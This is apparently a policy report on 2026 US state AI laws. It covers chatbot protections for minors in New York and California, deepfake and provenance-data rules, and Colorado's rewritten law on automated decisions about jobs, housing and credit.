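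New York's legislature passed S 9051 on June 5, and Hochul signed it on October 28, during her reelection campaign. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Bores sponsored the bill, and Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media helped write it. The law forbids operators to provide minors with any of 12 features it lists as "unsafe".

Some of these, such as promoting self-harm, producing sexually explicit content and encouraging secrecy, resemble items on California's list. Others go further. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the minor, or present anything as its own opinion. It may not flatter the minor at all, whereas California's list covers only flattery out of proportion to the context. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation.

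| | California SB 1119 | New York S 9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | July 1, 2027, for most duties | January 1, 2027 |
| Standard | Reasonable measures | Prohibition |
| Use of earlier conversations | Off unless a parent allows it | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions |
| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | None |
| Parents | Control the settings and may receive crisis notices | No role |
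| Outside checks | Risk assessments and audits | None |

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's law is stronger than California's on what a chatbot may say to a child, but California requires much more testing and documentation. Those requirements may matter more in the long run, because a regulator can hardly read every conversation.

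### A 15-year-old mentions self-harm

Suppose that in August 2027 a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she has been cutting herself. The operator knows her age, and her account is linked to a parent's.

Under New York's 2025 law, the operator of a companion chatbot must detect signs that a user may self-harm and promptly refer the user to a crisis service. It must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

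S 9051-B also limits the rest of the conversation. The chatbot may not promote or facilitate self-harm, suggest that the minor keep the conversation secret, discourage her from seeking help from an adult or a professional, or say that it is worried about her as a friend. The next day it may not use what she disclosed, because the law bars drawing on a minor's health information from an earlier session. It also may not ask about her feelings unprompted. These rules block a common way of building attachment, but they also seem to bar the chatbot from following up to ask whether she is safe.

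California's SB 1119 requires a timely and clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. The operator must then judge whether there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. If there is, it must notify the parent, give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line, or both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child, and it must not send the notice if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

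So a mention of self-harm doesn't always trigger a message to a parent, although CalMatters described the law that way. A separate section requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". This could mean that the conversations revealed the harm or that they caused it. If it means they revealed it, the girl's own account of serious cutting would be enough to require notice. The operator must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help her family if they later sued.

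### Age checks and parental control

These protections for minors work only if the operator can tell who is a minor. According to Brennen, the question of how to determine age has split the parties more than any other part of the chatbot laws, and Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Some proposals would ban children from using AI companions. The federal GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18, and Orrick reports that it cleared a Senate committee unanimously on April 30.

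California relies mainly on an age signal that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app under an earlier state law. The signal gives the user's age bracket, so the chatbot company doesn't have to inspect an ID. New York requires operators to offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor, and they must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

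The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of the bill because it would force adults through age checks too. The final law protects only users whom the operator actually knows to be minors, but before offering anyone the restricted features, the operator must use an approved method to establish that the user is not a known minor. The objection therefore still holds for any company that wants to sell simulated companionship to adults.

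A company can avoid age checks by giving everyone the version meant for children, which California explicitly allows. This might barely affect a homework helper, but it would restrict a general assistant much more, because its adult users in California would start with a two-hour daily limit and in New York it could never express an opinion to anyone. Most large companies will probably check ages, which would reduce adults' privacy, though New York's deletion rule and California's age brackets limit the loss.

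Parental control also raises a privacy problem for the child. Some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, and a few are in danger at home. California's exception for notices that risk serious harm addresses this, but only if the operator can tell from a conversation that a parent is dangerous. New York avoids the problem by giving parents no role, so a parent who thinks a companion is good for a lonely 17-year-old cannot allow it.

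### Speech and cost

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined. She said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the ban on suggesting that a chatbot is a human character would, on its face, stop a general chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a 16-year-old studying history, which is unlikely to be the kind of harm the sponsors had in mind. The attorney general can write clarifying rules, but the law takes effect nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

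CCIA (2026) argued in June that the bill was an unworkable ban. It said teenagers over 13 should keep the benefits of online resources, and New York was adding a conflicting layer of rules before anyone could measure the effect of its 2025 law. The final text leaves the 2025 law in force, and an operator can comply with both, so "conflicting" seems too strong. But CCIA is right that New York acted before it had much evidence about the earlier law, which had applied for only seven months when the legislature voted. Bores replied to critics that lawmakers could not keep telling parents they were neglecting their children's safety. That is a reason to act quickly, but it does not settle whether this design is right.

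The cost objection is mostly about differences between states. Engine warns that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, and that private lawsuits are especially hard on small companies. Shared requirements reduce this problem somewhat, since one good crisis protocol can probably be used in many states. California also exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032 and lets a company use one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots. Small operators must still do the assessment, set the defaults and build the parental controls.

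### AI toys

New York and California went further with AI chatbot toys, temporarily banning their sale. On November 24 Hochul signed S 9408-A, a five-year moratorium on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots in New York. The law covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet to converse with children, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day. The ban begins on February 22, 2027, so stores could still sell the toys during the 2026 holiday season.

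The governor's office cited a consumer watchdog's tests of chatbot toys marketed for ages 3 to 12. Hochul said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The Toy Association, the industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums and would rather the state study the toys first, according to *AI chatbot toy ban* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

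In September, Newsom had signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16. A temporary ban is easier to defend for toys than for general chatbots, because such toys are made for young children and removing them from stores requires no age checks on adults. Both bans will expire unless legislators renew them, so the states have several years to do the kind of study the industry asked for.

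## How do the new laws treat sexual deepfakes, political deepfakes and unlabelled AI content?

States are toughest on sexual deepfakes, and in 2026 Minnesota became the first to ban the tools that make them. Most states with laws on political deepfakes only require a label. Four states require developers to embed hidden data in AI-made images, video and sound to show where a file came from. All these laws work best against companies that do business in the United States. They are much weaker against foreign websites, and weaker still against software that people run on their own computers.

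Legislators have agreed on deepfakes more easily than on most AI subjects, but they passed deepfake laws slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, counted 58 new deepfake laws by late July, compared with 64 by the same point in 2025. Ballotpedia, in *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (2026), had counted 15 by early April, so about three-quarters of the 58 came in the next four months. As with AI laws in general, the legislative calendar could explain both the increase after early April and the small drop from 2025.

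### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture, and from nudifying pictures for them (Minnesota Legislature, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*). To nudify means to show an intimate body part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that person. The law also bans advertising such a service.

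Minnesota's ban on AI nudification has no exception for operators who didn't intend their product to be used this way, or for images whose subjects consented. It can therefore cover a general image generator whose filters fail, as well as apps sold to undress people in photographs. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law, but by September 4 a federal judge had twice refused to block it, Longworth reported in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026).

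The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 200 fake images could in theory cost an operator $100 million. The state must spend the money on services for crime victims. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times actual damages, including damages for mental suffering, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order against the operator.

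The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. This protects traditional photo editing programs, which an artist could use to paint a fake nude by hand. The exemption is less clear for a program that adds an AI feature to do the same work from one typed sentence, but that feature probably loses the exemption even though the rest of the program keeps it.

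### Liability for toolmakers and their suppliers

Forty-eight states have laws on sexual deepfakes, by Ryan's count, and these have mostly targeted the person who makes or shares an image. That person may be anonymous, or a teenager who can't pay damages, and a case against one user doesn't stop others from using the same tool. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes HF 1606 as part of a shift toward regulating the tools and platforms, and notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

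California's AB 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, also lets victims sue a business that knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service keep running, for instance by hosting it or processing its payments. The law presumes that a business is liable if it receives evidence of what the service does and fails to cut the service off within 30 days. MultiState had expected more states to pursue payment processors, hosts and cloud providers in 2026. Minnesota's law is stricter with the operator because it requires no warning first, but California's approach is probably more useful when the operator is out of reach.

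The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), or HB 276, is less strict than Minnesota's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires an online image service to verify the consent of the person depicted before giving a user a fake intimate image, and to keep the record for seven years. A service can avoid liability by blocking intimate images altogether and publishing its policy. Minnesota's law does not give general image generators such a clear way to comply.

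Utah's law is also harder for victims to use. A victim need not prove actual damages, but the complaint must give specific facts showing that the service does not qualify for protection. If a court dismisses the complaint and then the amended version, the victim must pay the company's legal fees for the second round. The company will hold much of the evidence about whether its filters worked, so some victims with good cases may decide not to risk suing.

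The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to have a process for removing such images. A platform must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid notice and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Advocates have complained of inconsistent removals and expect strong enforcement to require lawsuits, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). The removal duty begins only after someone has posted the image and the victim has found it. The duty to find identical copies also would not cover the slightly different pictures that a nudification tool can produce each time.

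### Foreign sites and home computers

Suppose a student in Minnesota uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudification site run from abroad and posts the resulting image. The classmate can sue the operator in her home county, because HF 1606 gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if either party lives in the state. But she may never learn who runs the site, and a Minnesota judgment is hard to collect overseas. The federal act should get the post removed. The student may be liable under the older laws on making and sharing such images, and the advertising ban could make the site harder for other students to find.

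Blocking the site's payments or hosting, as AB 621 encourages, would hurt its business more but might not end it, since operators can move to foreign hosts and take cryptocurrency. Still, most users of these sites probably want something quick and easy, so each added obstacle should reduce the number of victims somewhat.

The student could also run an open model, whose files anyone can download, on his own laptop. Utah's consent rule would not apply, because its definition of an image service excludes processing done solely on the user's device. Minnesota's ban covers software as well as websites, so it may apply to whoever offers the program for download. But the ban cannot remove copies that people already have, and no company sees what they make with them. The law still depends on catching the person who made the images or removing the images once they appear online.

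### Political deepfakes

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with laws on political deepfakes in July 2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures also counts 31, according to Axios, with 29 laws in effect and two, in California and Hawaii, blocked by courts. Ryan's figure of 33 includes Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. The other extra state may be Pennsylvania, whose 2025 law MultiState groups with laws on digital replicas (AI copies of real people).

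Five of the states adopted their laws in 2026. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, kept by an advocacy group that supports these laws, dates the laws in Maine, Tennessee and Vermont to March, before the period this report covers, Maryland's to May and Louisiana's to June. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two similar bills in 2024. Bills also failed in 2026 in Connecticut, Iowa, Missouri and Oklahoma, among other states, despite the approaching midterm elections.

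Most of these laws require a disclaimer. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires the file itself to record which tool was used and when the content was created. A campaign that adds the disclaimer can generally run the ad, however misleading it is, though other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

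A few states ban deceptive political deepfakes even when they are labelled: Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, according to MultiState. Axios instead counts Oregon among the states that require disclosure, which fits that state's 2024 law better. Maryland's new ban took effect on June 1, 2026, and applies all year. Only the state can enforce it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), whereas most states let the candidate in the deepfake sue whoever paid for it. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* adds that Maryland's elections administrator can act on credible reports of misinformation.

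States that limit their political deepfake rules to election season usually apply them for the 90 days before an election. For the midterms of November 3, 2026, that window opened on August 5. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. A short window restricts less speech, but a fake released in the spring can damage a candidate's reputation well before the rules apply. Many laws also exempt news organizations, platforms and obvious satire.

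It is unclear whether labels help voters much. Kuckuk (2025), testifying to Vermont lawmakers for the National Conference of State Legislatures, said that research had not clearly shown that labels work, that their effects were small, and that a label might hurt the campaign using it. If labels do hurt campaigns, the rule may discourage honest campaigns from using deepfakes but give dishonest ones a reason to leave the label off. Kuckuk also said that campaigns did not yet use deepfakes much, but by August 2026 Axios described AI-generated attack ads as "rampant".

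Disclaimer rules and bans both work best on campaigns and political committees, which have names, bank accounts and lawyers. Someone posting anonymously from abroad two days before an election will ignore both. A ban lets a court order the removal of a fake even if it is labeled, but even a fast court may act too late.

### How provenance data works

Provenance data is information in a file about its origin and later changes. An image generator can attach a record of which tool made the picture and when, then sign it cryptographically. Software that opens the file checks the signature and displays the record, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed contents. A developer can also add a watermark, a slight pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find.

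California, Utah, Washington and Connecticut require such data in images, video and audio, but not in AI-written text, which is much harder to mark.

| State | Start | Developers covered | Duties for platforms and camera makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | August 2, 2026 | Any with a publicly accessible system, since September 30 | Platforms from 2027, cameras from 2028 |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Those with over 1 million monthly users | None |
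| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Those with over 1 million monthly users | Platforms from 2027, cameras from 2028 |
| Washington | February 1, 2027 | Those with over 1 million monthly users | None |

California passed the first of these laws in 2024. From August 2, covered companies had to embed hidden data, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The visible label did little to prevent deception, since someone trying to fool people would not choose it. Each detection tool only had to recognize its own company's output, so a person with a suspicious picture might have to try several companies' tools. Some of the tools were still missing on August 18, according to Gonzalez's *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (2026).

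Newsom signed SB 1000, a rewrite of the California AI Transparency Act, on September 30, and it took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the million-user threshold, so small developers now have duties too. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative*, published while the bill was pending, reported that it would also drop the visible label, replace the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures, and let companies use compliant tools made by others. According to the bill's findings, provenance technology "is still developing".

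Connecticut's rule, part of SB 5, excludes minor edits such as resizing and requires data that is hard to remove, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* notes that the rule applies only where this is commercially and technically feasible. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) has similar terms, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Utah allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Its text also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because an AI developer can apparently satisfy part of the rule by naming a camera manufacturer.

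### How the data gets lost

A screenshot of an AI image doesn't include the record attached to the original file. Platforms can also delete the record when they compress an upload. Watermarks usually last longer, but heavy editing can destroy them, and someone running an open model may be able to turn them off.

Washington requires developers to make the data difficult to remove, but a developer complies automatically by using a common technical standard for watermarks or metadata. The law names the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, as an example. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a record that disappears in a screenshot, which is weaker protection than "difficult to remove" suggests. This may be a reasonable compromise, since every known method can be defeated.

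Utah deals more directly with accidental loss of provenance data. From 2027, large social media, mass messaging and search platforms there must let users inspect this data, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From the same date, California will require large platforms to detect it. These duties should help users who share an AI picture without meaning to mislead anyone, which is probably how much unlabeled AI content spreads. They do little to stop someone from removing the data before uploading.

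A picture with missing data may still be fake. The camera rules for 2028 may help, because they will give photographers a way to show that an image came from a camera. Utah lets users turn that feature off. This protects photographers who don't want to record when a picture was taken, but it also means that many genuine photographs will carry no record.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June on labeling AI-generated content. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on it, according to MultiState.

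### Advertising

New York already requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made people, in their ads. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* (2026) calls this the first state law of its kind. The duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows about the performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

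California adopted a similar rule in 2026, along with one on AI-altered pictures of real estate, which Wisconsin also regulates. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a bill on AI ads that create false impressions, MultiState reports. In July, Hawaii went beyond disclosure and prohibited deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent, according to Axios. Disclosure has a better chance of working in advertising than in politics, because a company selling a product is usually easy to identify and wants to stay in business. New York's fines are small compared with the cost of a large campaign, though, so whether big advertisers comply will depend more on their reputations than on the penalty.

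## What rules now govern automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit?

From January 1, 2027, a company that uses software to help reject a job applicant, tenant or borrower in Colorado must explain the software's role and often must offer a human review. Colorado's 2024 act would also have required companies to guard against discrimination by the software, but legislators removed that duty before it took effect. Connecticut and California added narrower rules in 2026, mainly on hiring, firing and layoffs.

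### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

On April 9, 2026, less than three months before Colorado's SB 205 was due to take effect, xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to block the law, alleging that it violated several parts of the US Constitution, according to HR Dive (2026). The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

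The Justice Department argued that two parts of SB 205 violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. One required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a tool that looks neutral puts people of one race or sex at a disadvantage. The other exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states.

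No court had ruled on these claims when the legislature acted. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace SB 205, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27. The order gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted a new law or implementing rules to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. Weiser could not investigate or penalize violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court's decision on an injunction.

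In March, the Colorado governor's working group proposed that companies explain adverse decisions, offer human review and keep records for three years, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The replacement law, SB 189, which the legislature had before it by May 1 and passed on May 12, includes all three requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but the proposal came before it, and the June 30 deadline would have forced a decision anyway.

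SB 189 removed the provisions that the Justice Department had attacked, so any further challenge would probably need a different argument, such as that the required explanations are compelled speech. The existing case could still delay SB 189's start date, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described the suit as active and enforcement as suspended.

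### The two acts compared

SB 205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems. SB 189 instead regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used in a decision about a person. Both acts apply to "consequential decisions" in fields such as employment, housing, lending, education and insurance.

| | 2024 act (SB 205) | 2026 act (SB 189) |
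|---|---|---|
| Threshold for coverage | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Regular assessments by most deployers, plus a risk-management program | None |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Specific duties for developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
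| Notice | Before the decision, with reasons after an adverse one | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days after an adverse one |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |
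| Effective date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The biggest losses are in the second, third and fourth rows. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programs among the most controversial parts of SB 205. Together they would have required a company to look for discrimination before anyone complained, whereas SB 189 mostly requires it to act after it has turned someone down.

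Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still requires developers to give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for human review. Developers must also report significant updates. But the act does not require them to test for bias, so a developer that has never looked for a problem may have no known risk to disclose.

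Besides requiring disclosure, SB 189 sets rules for liability. If a court finds that a decision influenced by ADMT broke Colorado's discrimination laws, it must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or marketed it. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. Because of this, Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

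SB 189 does not cover advertising, so an employer's ad system could show a vacancy mostly to young men without triggering any notice under the act. It also exempts fraud prevention and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. Most insurance and health care decisions fall under separate rules.

### How much must the software matter?

SB 189 applies only if the software's output is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The act leaves the attorney general to clarify this threshold, which will determine how many employers, landlords and lenders the law covers.

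In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) presented the public with a choice between two tests for when an automated system's output would be covered. The broader test would cover output unless its effect on the decision was trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. The narrower test would cover output only if it was a substantial factor, and a company could avoid coverage by showing that independent information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the narrower test in an interim draft on October 6.

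Both versions presume that software matters enough to be covered if it scores, ranks or screens a person, the decision-maker sees the result or works from a list the software has filtered, and the final decision agrees with the result. Under the narrower version, a company can rebut this presumption with evidence that a knowledgeable person with authority to decide independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

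The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the narrower test but objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer can reach the same answer as the software for separate reasons. This is true, but a company with such a reviewer can use the review to rebut the presumption. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what influenced a recruiter's thinking, and the company would hold nearly all the evidence.

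CCIA (2026) objected to the threshold, which it considers much lower than California's. By contrast, EPIC and two other advocacy groups told the attorney general in October that the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that in March 2027 an accountant in Denver applies for a job that attracts 200 applications. Software scores and ranks all of them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The accountant is ranked 140th and rejected.

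The software almost certainly counts as a material influence, even under the narrower test. It ranked her, it determined which applications the recruiter saw, and the rejection matched its ranking. The employer can't claim an independent review, because nobody at the company read her application. The answer could be different if the recruiter had read all 200 applications and glanced at the ranking afterwards.

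SB 189 sets the basic duties, and the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) adds most of the deadlines:

| When | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the software | Post a clear notice, for instance through a link near the application form |
| Within 30 days after the decision | Explain the decision, the software's role and the applicant's rights |
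| Immediately online, or within 10 business days by email | On request, identify the software, its developer and the data it used |
| Within 45 days of a request for data or a correction | Tell the applicant what it has done about the request |
| Within 10 days of a request for human review | Confirm that it has received the request |
| Within 45 days of a request for human review | Finish the review and give her the result with reasons |

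The draft rules require the explanation to be specific. The employer could give "credit score and length of employment" as the reason for the rejection, but not "internal standards." If the software inferred something about the accountant, such as her socioeconomic status from her address and past jobs, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose her score if the score was a main reason for the rejection. An employer that cannot explain how the software influenced the decision would violate the rule, so buying a tool whose results nobody can interpret could be risky.

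She can then ask for her data. Under the August draft, she would receive all the information specific to her that went into the decision, including her final rank, and the names of the sources. The Chamber wants companies to have to disclose only the categories of data and sources. It argues that revealing scores could help people work out how a proprietary model operates, and that companies often can't trace data through several vendors. The tracing objection seems stronger than the secrecy one, because SB 189 already lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so.

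Suppose the data shows the software recorded three years of experience instead of thirteen. She can have this corrected, and the employer must then make the decision again with the right figure. If the wrong figure came from a data broker and the employer has no documents to support it, her word is enough under the draft rules. But she cannot demand a correction just because she thinks a score of 41 was too low.

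She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must consider the available evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply accept the software's output. The August draft adds that the reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker where feasible, and may not use ADMT in the review. The employer can refuse if review is not commercially reasonable, but it must show this with specific evidence, such as its size, the cost and the harm to the applicant. An employer that automatically rejected 180 applicants will probably argue that it cannot review them all, though only those who ask are entitled to a review.

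This process may be too slow to help the accountant. The employer can take 30 days to explain the rejection and another 45 to review it, so she may wait two and a half months even if she asks for review on the day she gets the explanation. The draft rules call for the employer to suspend the adverse decision during the review "where possible", but an employer that needs an accountant will often have hired someone else by then.

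If the employer ignores her, she cannot sue under SB 189. She can complain to the attorney general, who must give the employer 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The 60-day requirement expires in 2030. She can still sue under existing discrimination law if she has evidence that the software treated her unfairly because of her sex, age or race. The employer's explanation may help her find that evidence.

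### Tenants and borrowers

The August draft gives tenants more protection than it gives most job applicants. When a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that human review is commercially reasonable. In its main example, a property manager declines to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant discovers that the software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared him of. The software lacks the result of the investigation, so running it again would not help, and a reviewer must read the tenant's evidence.

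The rules can also apply when the tenant gets the apartment on worse terms. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord relies on software to charge a $2,500 deposit, although other tenants paid as little as $1,500 for a unit of the same size. The landlord must give the reason, in this case a lack of recent rental history. SB 189 covers differences in price only if they are likely to limit a person's access, so a slightly higher deposit might not qualify.

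Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already require lenders to explain many refusals. Colorado lets lenders use the same notice if they add the information about the software and the borrower's rights. The draft also accepts a lighter review for less important credit. If the software rejects a shopper's application for a store credit card because her credit score is below the cutoff, the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly. This seems reasonable for a store card, though the review does little for a borrower whose circumstances don't fit the model.

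### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. At a hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short time for compliance and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

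Weiser's office kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber replied that the promise is not binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. That objection is reasonable, although companies have known the statute's main duties since May. Without knowing every detail of the rules, they can still set up notices and human review, but they would find it harder to build a system that names each source of personal data.

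### California's rules

California also has rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's privacy regulator wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, separately from the summer's legislation. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply to fewer systems than Colorado's but give people stronger rights over some of those systems.

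California's rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, have personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's rules cover businesses of any size, as well as nonprofits. California also regulates software only if it substantially replaces human judgment. A company can avoid California's rules if someone who understands the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

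The Denver accountant's employer would probably not qualify for that exception in California, because no human reviewed her application. If the company was large enough, it would generally have to let applicants opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. Another exception covers hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception has good reason to test its tool for bias, which SB 189 does not directly require.

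SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, limits automated firing. He had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025. It makes sense to start with stricter limits on firing, because losing an existing income usually does more immediate damage than having an application rejected.

### Connecticut, New York and Virginia

Connecticut passed SB 5 on its third attempt at a major AI law, after two bills numbered SB 2 failed in 2024 and 2025. SB 5 is a collection of narrower measures, including a regulatory sandbox that lets companies test new products under relaxed rules. Its employment provisions concern disclosure, and the duty to tell job applicants about automated tools begins in October 2027.

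Connecticut's rule on layoffs started earlier. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there have had to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they file notices under the WARN Act, the federal law that requires advance warning of mass layoffs. Epstein Becker Green describes the same provision differently, as covering job cuts that involve AI-assisted decision-making. A company might use AI to choose which workers to dismiss, or it might dismiss them because AI can do their work, and a useful count of AI-related layoffs would separate the two.

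Any such count will also depend on how employers explain their decisions. A company that buys an AI system, reorganizes a department and then cuts 50 jobs can plausibly attribute the cuts to the reorganization. The notices may still include the clearest cases, but a low total would not show that AI is eliminating few jobs.

Governor Kathy Hochul has not yet decided whether to sign New York's bill on reporting AI's effects on jobs. Another New York bill, S 1169, is closer to Colorado's 2024 act and targets algorithmic discrimination directly. It was not among the main AI bills that passed in June. Virginia's HB 797 called for a study.

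### Is disclosure enough?

The main argument against the new approach is that a company can explain every decision and still discriminate. If the accountant's prospective employer used software that marked down gaps in employment, women who took time off to raise children would rank lower on average. Each could receive a prompt and accurate explanation that mentioned the gap, and might think it was a fair reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares the results for many applicants. SB 205's impact assessments might have found it, but SB 189 doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

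In an August notice, Weiser's office asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done and the results, or say that they had done none. Such a rule would not require testing, but an employer might hesitate to buy a hiring tool from a developer that admitted it had never checked for bias.

Defenders of the rewrite can reply that SB 205 never protected anyone, because companies' objections that it was unworkable kept it from taking effect. They can also point out that discrimination was illegal before either act. SB 189 expressly keeps existing civil rights law in force, and neither using software nor complying with the act is a defense.

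The reply is persuasive about SB 205 as written but less persuasive as an argument against any duty to test. A state could require employers to compare a hiring tool's results by sex and race once a year without adopting the rest of the 2024 act. Illinois took another narrow approach in January 2026, when its civil rights law began prohibiting employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, even if the effect is unintended.

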